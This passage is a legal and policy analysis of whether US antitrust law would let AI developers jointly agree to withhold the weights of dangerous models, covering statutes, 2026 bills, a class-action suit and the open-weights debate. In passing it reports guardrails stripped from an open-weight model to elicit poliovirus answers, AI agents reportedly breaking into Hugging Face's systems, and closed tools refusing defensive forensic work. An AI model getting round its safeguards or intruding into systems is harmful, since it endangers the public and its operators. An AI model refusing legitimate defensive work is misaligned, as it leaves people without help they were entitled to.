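The Act therefore makes a lawsuit less dangerous but does not prevent one or guarantee its outcome. It would also protect only part of an agreement on weights. Developers could jointly design and run a test for dangerous capabilities, because the Act covers joint research and experimental testing. But in the passage Felstead quotes, the Act excludes agreements "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a member's products, so it would not cover an agreement to withhold the weights of a model that failed the test.

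Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that develop technical standards. An industry body that wrote a release threshold through an open process might qualify, but the Act would protect only the body, not the companies taking part in it.

### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, offers a full defence to antitrust suits, but only for agreements that the government initiates, approves and supervises. The process has five main steps:

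1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes, and consults industry. The President may delegate this to a Senate-confirmed official, who normally needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting anyone.
2. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, after inviting public comment.
3. Companies and officials develop the agreement at meetings that the official chairs and that representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend. The official announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and has a transcript made. Interested members of the public may attend, unless the subject justifies closing the doors.
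4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. A federal employee attends the meetings at which members carry out the agreement. The official or the Attorney General can change or end it at any time, and it expires after five years unless they renew their findings.

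A company facing a civil or criminal case under federal antitrust law, or a similar state law, can then raise the defence. It has to prove that it followed the rules, that the agreement covered its actions, and that the government actively supervised the agreement. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

An agreement to withhold weights would be an unusual use of section 708, because it would keep a product off the market. The FTC describes section 708 agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems, and gives the example of companies making ships available to the Defense Department in an emergency. Still, the text refers broadly to agreements that "help provide for the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) notes that the Act's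 definition of national defense includes preparing for national emergencies. A President who believed that releasing a model's weights would let criminals attack power grids could plausibly use section 708.

Such an agreement would depend on the President wanting it, though, and the process can be slow. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government used section 708 for an agreement on medical supplies. It took effect in August 2020, five months after the President declared a national emergency.

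### The television exemption of 1990

The closest precedent for asking the government only for an antitrust exemption comes from television. *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (MacCarthy, 1995) traces the history of broadcasters' common code of conduct, which they gave up in the early 1980s after the Justice Department sued over its limits on advertising. By the end of the decade, Congress wanted less violence on television, but broadcasters were wary of agreeing on new standards.

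Congress responded with the Television Program Improvement Act of 1990. Its operative text, a single sentence in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, exempted joint discussions and agreements in the television industry from the antitrust laws if they were limited to developing and distributing voluntary guidelines on violence. Networks, producers and cable companies did not need to get approval or notify anyone. The exemption did not cover agreements that resulted in a boycott, and it lasted three years from December 1, 1990.

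The industry took most of that time to agree on anything. ABC, CBS and NBC issued joint standards in December 1992, two years into the exemption. The findings in a later House bill, *H.R. 5350*, describe the broadcasters' guidelines as a promise to avoid gratuitous or excessive violence. The independent stations' association, INTV, adopted its own guidelines and a system of parental advisories in June 1993, according to a letter it sent to the Justice Department (1993) that November, two weeks before the exemption expired.

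Congress soon became dissatisfied with these measures. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, it required new television sets to include the V-chip, a device that lets parents block programmes by their rating. It also pressed the industry to create the ratings, and the Federal Communications Commission was ready to recommend a system if broadcasters did not. The industry produced one within about a year.

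This history suggests that competitors may not act quickly even when they have antitrust immunity. Broadcasters had immunity for two years before the networks agreed, and they produced ratings faster when a regulator was waiting to act. AI developers may have stronger reasons to hurry, since several have publicly said that they fear what their own models could do. They would also need more protection than the broadcasters had, because the 1990 Act covered only voluntary guidelines, which a network could ignore. Breaking an agreement on weights would be more serious than airing one violent programme, because a single developer that did so would defeat the agreement's purpose for that model.

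### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 paper, Felstead proposes amending the research statute to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. Developers would have to agree on the restrictions through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, in response to a specific trigger such as a newly discovered capability. Felstead's proposal is meant for pauses in development, but a similar amendment could cover limits on releasing weights if it also removed the statute's exclusion for agreements on distribution.

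This amendment would exempt developers from the per se rule and, once they had notified the agencies, from treble damages. But they could still lose under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks most joint safety work might well survive that test, but Just Security warns that, under it, public safety is a weak justification for restraints such as a coordinated delay. Congress would have to add a sentence telling courts to consider public safety.

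For sharing information, Felstead prefers a full exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under that law, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) repeats both proposals more briefly and adds that some exchanges between AI laboratories might already fall within the 2015 law. Such an exemption would let developers warn one another about a dangerous capability but not agree to withhold the weights.

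The Law Reform Institute, an advocacy group, drafted a similar exemption for AI in May 2025. By the following summer, members of Congress had extended the idea from sharing information to limiting releases. Their texts differ in ways that matter for model weights.

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding to the annual defence bill, would protect companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI. Read literally, it protects the exchange but not the agreement that follows. A plaintiff could argue that developers were free to discuss withholding weights but not to promise to do so. Developers would also lose their protection if the Justice Department or the FTC determined that they were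 acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Those who signed an agreement under a friendly administration could therefore lose their immunity under the next one.

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, offered a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill in July. The text in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) drops the clause about agency determinations but still protects only the exchange of information or assistance.

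Ten days later Schiff and Banks introduced a bill that corrects this. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to limit the release, deployment or training of AI, among other things. Before acting, companies must give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The bill lists six kinds of security risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over an AI system.

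An agreement among companies to withhold weights probably falls within this bill, because publishing weights is a way of releasing AI and a model that helps people build weapons poses one of the risks the bill lists. An article in Just Security supports the bill. The article's writers had drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. The article gives examples of agreements other than withholding weights. Companies could agree to offer a new model only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese laboratories cannot distil it, or to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release. An agreement limited to weights would not stop distillation, because a laboratory can distil a hosted model through ordinary access and then publish the weights of its copy.

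The bill has some weaknesses as legal protection for withholding weights. Companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing a listed risk was their "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other. A company that sells access to its models would find that hard to prove, because it profits when a rival stops giving away a substitute. A plaintiff would point to that profit as evidence of another purpose. Since immunity is a defence that companies have to prove in court, they might spend years producing documents before they won.

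In other respects the bill protects too much. One of the risks it lists is that AI could reduce a developer's ability to restrict access to it or disable it. Publishing a model's weights always reduces that ability, even when the model is harmless. Developers might therefore claim protection for an agreement to stop publishing weights altogether, although a court could read the clause as covering only AI that resists control.

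The sponsors also describe the exclusions more broadly than the bill does. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as outside the bill, but the bill applies that exclusion only to its protection for sharing information. Price-fixing would still fail the test of exclusive purpose, but a boycott might pass it, for example if cloud companies agreed not to rent computers to anyone running a certain open-weight model.

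The table compares this bill with the three older statutes.

| | Research statute | Section 708 | 1990 television exemption | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Rule of reason; actual damages after notification | Defence to civil and criminal suits | Antitrust laws do not apply | Defence, though the Justice Department can still seek an injunction in some cases |
| Government's role | Receives notification | Initiates, approves and supervises | None | Receives notice in advance |
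| Similar state laws | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered if consistent with federal law |
| Expiry | None | Five years for each agreement, renewable | Three years | None |
| Covers joint withholding of weights | No | Possibly | No | Probably |

None of the 2026 texts has become law. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker, lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction on July 23. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, though "sought" in the headline suggests the exemption did not last.

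Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption, which would cover a coordinated slowdown in development. The administration replied that they were digging a moat against competitors. That response is a reason to keep a request about weights separate and narrow.

### Clauses for an immunity limited to weights

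A statute written for model weights could be narrower than the Schiff–Banks bill and still give developers more certainty. It would need at least six clauses, shown in italics in the outline below.

**Covered conduct.** *Developers may agree to delay or refrain from publishing the weights of a covered model. They may share test results, appoint a common tester and set penalties for breach, as far as the agreement requires.* This wording protects the promise itself as well as the talks that lead to it, which Latta's text may not do. It allows penalties because a breach is irreversible, so members need a way to deter one. It excludes training and hosted access so that companies cannot use an agreement on weights to jointly slow research or limit what they sell. Congress could also cover limits on hosted access to hinder distillation, but the exemption would then let companies restrict much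 more of the market.

**Threshold.** *A model is covered if an independent tester removes its refusals and finds that it would substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. The tester must disregard any help already available from public weights.* The main danger is that developers will withhold harmless models to protect their sales. The rule's second sentence ends the restraint once someone else has published an equivalent model, since withholding would then reduce competition without making anyone safer. The members could choose and revise the tests, but they could not extend the agreement to models below the statutory standard.

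**Notice.** *The agreement takes effect when its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their names, the threshold and the risk. They must publish a summary within 14 days and report each change on the day they make it.* Advance notice prevents companies from inventing a safety reason after someone sues them. Members can act as soon as they file, which preserves the speed that is the main attraction of this route. The Schiff–Banks bill would keep the notices secret, but a public summary would let outsiders see what developers were withholding and why, without disclosing the details of a dangerous capability.

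**Exclusions for prices and customers.** *This Act does not protect any agreement on prices, customers, territories or wages, or any agreement to refuse to deal with a developer that has not joined.* The clause guards against safety talks turning into business negotiations, and it has to apply to the whole exemption, not just to information sharing. The ban on refusals to deal keeps large companies from denying chips or computing power to smaller rivals. It also removes one possible way to put pressure on a developer that publishes dangerous weights, but a government is better placed to apply that pressure than the developer's competitors are.

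**Duration.** *The exemption lasts five years, and each agreement ends after one year unless its members file a new notice. An agreement made before the exemption expires remains protected for models that its members are already withholding, until the tester clears them.* Annual filing keeps members from continuing a restraint out of habit. The continued protection for models already withheld prevents immunity from ending suddenly, as it could under the cybersecurity law of 2015. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps that law's liability protections in place only until December 11, 2026, while banks and utilities ask for an extension through 2035. If immunity for an agreement on weights lapsed in this way, members could no longer safely enforce their promises, and any of them could publish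 a model that was as dangerous as before.

**State-law and private suits.** *No one may recover damages under federal antitrust law, or any similar state law, for conduct that the notice describes and this Act covers. The Justice Department and the FTC may still seek an injunction.* Without this clause, a state attorney general or a class of customers could sue even if the federal agencies approved of the agreement. The Schiff–Banks bill takes its definition of the antitrust laws from the 2015 law, which includes state laws only as far as they are consistent with federal law. Litigants could dispute whether that definition includes a stricter state statute. Section 708's phrase "any similar law of any State" is clearer.

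Developers should still have to prove that they qualify, mostly with documents. A court would ask whether they filed the notice, whether the tester found the model above the threshold and whether they restricted anything else. It could often answer those questions early in a case, before the expensive exchange of evidence, whereas a test of exclusive purpose would likely lead to a long inquiry into motives. Congress could keep section 708's exception for companies that act in order to violate the antitrust laws, and require the plaintiff to prove that purpose.

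## Whether an agreement needs immunity at all

Developers need antitrust immunity only if their agreement would be illegal under existing law, or if its legality is so uncertain that their lawyers would advise against signing. No court has ruled on an agreement to withhold model weights, so the lawyers have to reason from cases about other industries, including beer and college football.

### A limit on output or on one kind of distribution

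Such an agreement is arguably illegal per se because competitors promise one another not to supply a product, in this case downloadable copies of any model above the threshold. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, that courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to limits on output. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise classes a joint refusal to make certain products as usually illegal per se. If the per se rule applied, a plaintiff would only have to prove that the agreement existed and, to collect damages, that it caused a loss.

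Developers would reply that they still sold access to the same models, so total output might fall very little. They could add that courts sometimes don't apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, an exception Felstead traces to the same football case.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar reply in *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980). Beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops interest-free short-term credit. They still competed on the price of beer, but the Court held the agreement illegal per se because free credit amounted to a discount. Customers value free weights too, and the members would jointly stop giving them away. A judge might distinguish the two cases because the developers would withhold only models that failed a test and could still publish the rest.

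The football case has another exception, for industries that could not offer their product without some agreement among competitors, as teams can't play a match without common rules. This exception fits AI badly, since developers have published weights for years without such an agreement.

Developers would do better to make the promise to withhold weights part of a joint project, because courts generally apply the rule of reason to a restraint that a productive collaboration needs. If developers tested one another's unreleased models and shared the results, for example, they could argue that nobody would take part without a promise to keep the weights of a failed model private. A plaintiff would answer that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without promising to withhold anything, although those tests covered only models already on sale.

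A court seems more likely to apply the rule of reason to a narrow agreement, with a high threshold and an outside tester, than to a general promise not to publish weights. The agreement would look worse if members kept a model from the public but shared it among themselves. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, raises this concern about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos. The article warns that a court could see the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

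### The effect on the members' revenue

An agreement to limit the release of weights is a harder case than most safety agreements because free models compete with the members' paid services. A business that can download a model and run it on rented hardware has an alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic, which limits what those companies can charge.

If a hosted service raised its price from $5 to $6 per million tokens because customers could no longer download a similar model, customers who together use a quadrillion tokens a year would overpay by $1 billion a year. Treble damages for one year would be $3 billion, and each member of the agreement could owe the whole sum. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust defendant that pays cannot make the others contribute. A small developer could therefore have to pay for a large one's overcharges.

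The size of the effect depends on who joins. If every member already sold only hosted access, the agreement would not take any free model off the market. Plaintiffs would struggle to show a loss, but the agreement would also achieve little. The legal risk rises when a company joins and withholds a dangerous model it would otherwise have published, which is also when the agreement does the most for safety.

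Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show harm to competition, usually within a defined market. The harm might look small if the market includes all AI models, because hosted services and weaker open-weight models would remain. But if the market is limited to the most capable downloadable models, the agreement's members might have removed most of the supply. Hospitals and banks that can't send confidential data to an outside company would be good witnesses for the narrower market.

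If the plaintiff succeeds, the developers must show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restraint would have achieved the same benefit. The plaintiff might propose delaying release for a fixed period while software makers fix flaws in their products, or releasing a version of the model trained without the dangerous material.

### Public safety as a defence

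Safety may not count as a benefit to competition, which is a problem for the developers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding, so a member could not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public.

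The U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule of reason covers only how a restraint affects competition, so defendants cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. It did not decide whether the society was right about the danger, and it called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also rejected the argument that engineers should get an exception because they work on large projects that affect public safety, reasoning that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

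Developers defending an agreement on weights would have to make much the same argument, that competition leads companies to publish models they shouldn't. Their facts would be better, because the engineers' rule suppressed price competition on every project, safe or unsafe, whereas an agreement on weights could be limited to models that an independent tester had found dangerous. Most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would also be people who had never bought anything from the developers. Felstead has general doubts about a safety defence, but he thinks a court might treat a monitored pause triggered by test results more charitably for reasons like these.

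The Court has not become more lenient since. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it told the college sports association to take any request for special treatment based on the nature of its industry to Congress.

Developers could try to describe safety as a benefit to competition by arguing that a catastrophe would make customers lose trust in every AI company, so the agreement protects demand. The engineers could have made the same argument about bridge collapses. Developers might also argue that publication discourages investment by letting rivals copy their work, but a developer can prevent that without an agreement by keeping its own weights private.

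*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* considers a narrower argument based on the rules of professions such as medicine and law. Some Supreme Court opinions have judged such rules under the rule of reason, a more lenient test. To qualify, a rule would have to come from a professional body, have no direct effect on price or output, and correct a market failure such as clients' inability to judge the quality of what they buy. A code that forbade individual engineers to build unsafe AI might meet these conditions. An agreement among companies to withhold weights would fit them poorly, since it would come from the sellers, directly remove a product, and protect third parties more than ill-informed customers. The paper calls the rule of reason a plausible argument for a professional code, but does not predict that the code would be upheld under it.

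### How the design changes the risk

Besides the three forms described earlier, Alaga and Schuett's plan for coordinated pauses includes a fourth, a pause required by law. The table adapts all four to the release of weights and gives the antitrust risk of each, based on Felstead.

| Version | What each developer does | What its rivals can rely on | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Decides alone whether to withhold, under public pressure | Its reputation | Little |
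| Shared auditor | Promises an auditor to withhold a model that fails, and similar models if a rival's fails | A set of separate contracts | Uncertain, with an argument for the rule of reason |
| Formal agreement | Makes the same promise directly to its rivals | A contract with them | Considerable, possibly per se |
| Legal requirement | Obeys a law | Government penalties | None for what the law requires |

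Developers may lawfully choose to withhold weights, even if several do so at once, as long as each decides independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege more than similar behaviour by competitors, since each may have reached the same decision alone. A developer could therefore publish its own threshold for withholding weights and keep to it. The legal risk rises if it announces that it will withhold weights as long as named rivals do the same, because the FTC can act against an offer to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose a truce on prices to its main competitor.

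When developers share an auditor, the main antitrust risk comes from their promise to withhold models similar to a rival's failed model. An agreement to pause development needs that promise because rivals might otherwise continue similar work. An agreement to limit the release of weights could drop it, because the auditor can test every model before publication and a rival's equally dangerous model should fail its own test. Each developer would then promise to withhold only its own failed models.

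Separate contracts may not be enough to avoid a finding of agreement, however. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court held that each distributor's knowing participation in the common plan was enough to show an agreement. A plaintiff would argue that each developer signed with the auditor mainly because it expected its rivals to sign too. The auditor would be safer if it offered every developer the same contract, kept each company's results from the others, and didn't let any developer make its signature conditional on the others signing. But with these precautions, each developer would also know less about what its rivals were going to do.

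A formal agreement gives members the most assurance but also leaves the most evidence. The written threshold sets out the terms of the restraint, and a notice that a model has failed is a communication between competitors about a future product. Monitoring and penalties show that members didn't expect one another to withhold weights out of self-interest. Members could leave these provisions vague, but they would be less sure of one another, and *p* in the two-developer game would fall.

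Without immunity, developers might also take on the legal risk of a binding agreement and still be unable to enforce it. A court will not order a company to keep a promise if keeping it would violate the Sherman Act, so a member that published a dangerous model could defend itself by arguing that the agreement was illegal.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Private plaintiffs can act quickly. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, four plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and seek to represent a nationwide class of subscribers, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The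 Frontier'* reports that they are from Florida and California.

The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Their complaint is therefore about private agreement and does not challenge efforts to obtain a government mandate.

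Stan reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the approving replies that day from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as acceptance. As confirmation, they cite a statement three days later by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

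The plaintiffs also argue that asking for a waiver showed that the companies recognised the antitrust risk, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one showed intent. The request is weak evidence of an agreement, since a careful company might ask for legal protection before agreeing to anything. But the plaintiffs' argument could still discourage other developers from asking.

The plaintiffs do not allege in their complaint that the safety concerns are fake. If the per se rule applies, or if a court follows *Professional Engineers* strictly, the plaintiffs can win even if the concerns are sincere.

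An agreement is harder to show. Executives who praise the same essay may simply share an opinion, and Amodei was proposing limits for companies to agree on later. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to slow down. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Lehane did not name it. The plaintiffs also have to prove a loss. Within a week of the alleged agreement, there was little sign that progress had slowed, and a court would have to estimate how good the products would have become without the agreement.

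The court had made no reported ruling by early December 2026, and the plaintiffs' allegations remain unproved.

A similar suit over weights would be easier to win. If developers had signed an agreement that set a threshold, plaintiffs would not need to infer an agreement from essays and social media posts. The loss would also be easier to measure. Economists often estimate how much the absence of a competitor raises prices, and a company that had planned to run a free model could show what it paid for hosted access instead.

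### The case for guidance instead of immunity

Many antitrust specialists still think that Congress should not change the law. For *AI & Antitrust*, published on November 17, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many of them would welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. At least one was open to both.

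The panel is a selection of experts whom the Chamber quotes without names, so its majority view is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks, but the experts' reasons are more useful. One thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can amend an outdated statute. A third opposed an exemption because they thought developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. This expert wanted regulation in advance instead, which is closer to a mandate than to an unprotected agreement.

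One panellist warned of industries that had used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited new members to a standards association to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. They cited the fire risk, but plastic was also a cheaper competitor. The Court upheld their liability. Companies that sell hosted access would be in a similar position if they voted on whether others could publish free models.

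Someone can oppose an exemption without expecting an agreement on weights to be legal. The panellist who relied most directly on *Professional Engineers* thought that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition, and feared that if they did, they would go on to weigh other social goals. Guidance based on that view would help developers run tests together but would probably not approve a promise to keep what they develop off the market.

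A developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The Department can say that it does not, say that it would sue, or decline to state its intentions, and it keeps the right to change its mind. Felstead suspects that laboratories have avoided the procedure because they would be more exposed than before if the Department declined to state its intentions.

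In a 2020 letter, the Department found that Avanci, a joint platform for licensing 5G patents, was unlikely to harm competition, according to ICLE, a research centre on law and economics. An important safeguard was that patent owners could still license their patents separately. An agreement on weights can't offer this, because its purpose is to stop members from releasing dangerous models separately. Developers would have to rely on other safeguards, such as a narrow threshold, an independent tester and a fixed end date.

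The agencies may also issue general guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. The old guidelines included a safe harbor for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. ICLE asked the agencies to restore it, as did *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

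The old 20% safe harbor would do little for frontier developers. A useful agreement on weights would need most of the leading companies, whose combined market share would probably far exceed 20%. The safe harbor also excluded agreements that are illegal per se, so developers would have to settle whether theirs was, which is the main legal question, before they could rely on it. A separate safe harbor covered research collaborations if at least three independent research efforts could take their place, but an agreement that left out three equally capable developers would not keep dangerous weights off the internet.

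Other comments asked for guidance specific to AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wanted guidance on safety and security collaboration. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked the agencies to apply the rule of reason to coordination on standards and safety testing, with safe harbors where appropriate. An agreement to withhold weights goes further than coordination on standards or testing, and developers could rely on the new guidelines only if the agencies addressed such an agreement explicitly. Felstead suggests that the agencies describe when a pausing arrangement would qualify for the rule of reason, and they could do the same for an agreement to withhold weights.

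Guidance would still be valuable. Individuals who violate the Sherman Act can face up to ten years in prison, so a clear statement that the Justice Department would not prosecute would reassure executives. The Department can also file its views in a private lawsuit, and a judge might find them persuasive.

But guidance does not bind judges, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A favourable letter would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing, for example. Private parties bring most antitrust suits, and they and the states are the most likely to seek treble damages, so most of the expected legal cost *S* would remain.

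Existing law, with better guidance, is probably enough for joint testing and for developers that set their own thresholds. But a binding agreement among rivals that penalizes publishing model weights would still be exposed to the lawsuits that could cost the most. A developer would take a large risk by signing one without a statute granting immunity.

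## The case against restricting open weights by either route

Many companies and policy researchers think the United States should not limit the release of model weights at all, whoever sets the threshold. In their view, open-weight models do a great deal of good and add little to the dangers that closed models and ordinary software already pose, so a mandate or an antitrust-immune agreement would do more harm than it prevented.

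### The open letter of July 2026

The best-known statement of this view is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, news broke four days earlier that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought prohibition was the wrong response and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

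For published weights, which no one can recall, protections that wait for a demonstrated harm would come too late.

The letter's first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware, none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, so none stood to lose business to open-weight rivals. Nvidia also profits from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, after their absence attracted attention. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it opposes every limit, because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*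 (2026), an August copy of the letter, lists about 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories were responding to a possible ban and did not discuss a capability threshold or an agreement among developers. Most of their arguments apply to both, though not equally strongly.

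### What users would lose

Open weights keep prices down. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host an open-weight model, and competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* cites GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

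Supporters of a threshold reply that it would not affect most cheap models. Even some open-weight developers accept that the most capable models need special treatment. Z.AI, which makes GLM, helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework proposes extra precautions only for a narrow subset of open-weight models, those whose capabilities in dangerous fields approach or match the frontier. However, these models also put the most pressure on the price of the best hosted services. And a fixed threshold that covers two or three models this year will cover many more in a few years, as ordinary models improve.

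The loss of competition is a stronger objection to a private agreement than to a mandate, because the companies that would profit from less competition would also choose the tests for releasing weights. Government officials have no sales to protect, but a mandate could remove more models from the market because no American developer could opt out.

Users also value control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and a clinic without a reliable internet connection can run a small one offline. Local developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Few of these uses need a model that could help someone build a weapon. But a bank that wants to search its confidential code for security flaws needs a model with the same skill that attackers want. A mandate would leave the bank without an American open-weight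 model above the threshold, whereas under an agreement it could still use a model from a developer that had not joined.

Restricting open weights would also limit outside research. Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and ordinary customer access does not provide them. With the weights, researchers can also check a developer's claims without its permission. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a model's training also requires the data and code. Developers could give selected researchers access to unpublished weights, but under a private agreement the companies would choose which researchers could examine their models. Congress could avoid this by including a right of access for independent researchers in a mandate.

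### Whether openness helps defenders

The signatories of the July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The Next Web reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems earlier that month, closed tools refused to help with the forensic work, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Anthropic's alternative is Project Glasswing, but Anthropic selects the participating organisations, and a small company under attack may not be one of them.

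Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders. His example in Anthropic's statement on open weights is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Techdirt (2026) replies that people have long made the same objection to open-source software, where openness led to faster fixes.

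The software comparison works reasonably well for cyberattacks, since a defender who finds a flaw can fix it, but badly for biology, since finding a weakness in the human immune system does not repair it. Open-source software also improves because its maintainers can issue a corrected version that most people want to install, whereas an attacker with a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

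A broad community may well develop better safeguards, as the letter claims, but the same difficulty applies because users can remove them. Tech Policy Press reports that this sometimes takes only minutes. In a test it describes, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese model without its guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The test shows that the model no longer refused, but not that its answer would have worked in a laboratory.

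Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this approach as more robust, but the available methods as immature overall. Filtering is less promising for cyber capabilities, because a model that writes good software has learned much of what it needs to attack software.

### How much danger publication adds

Opponents of restriction often say that only the harm added by publishing a model's weights should count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this marginal risk, the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Some harm is expected even if a developer does not publish, because criminals can already use search engines, textbooks, older open-weight models, and hosted models that users have tricked into answering.

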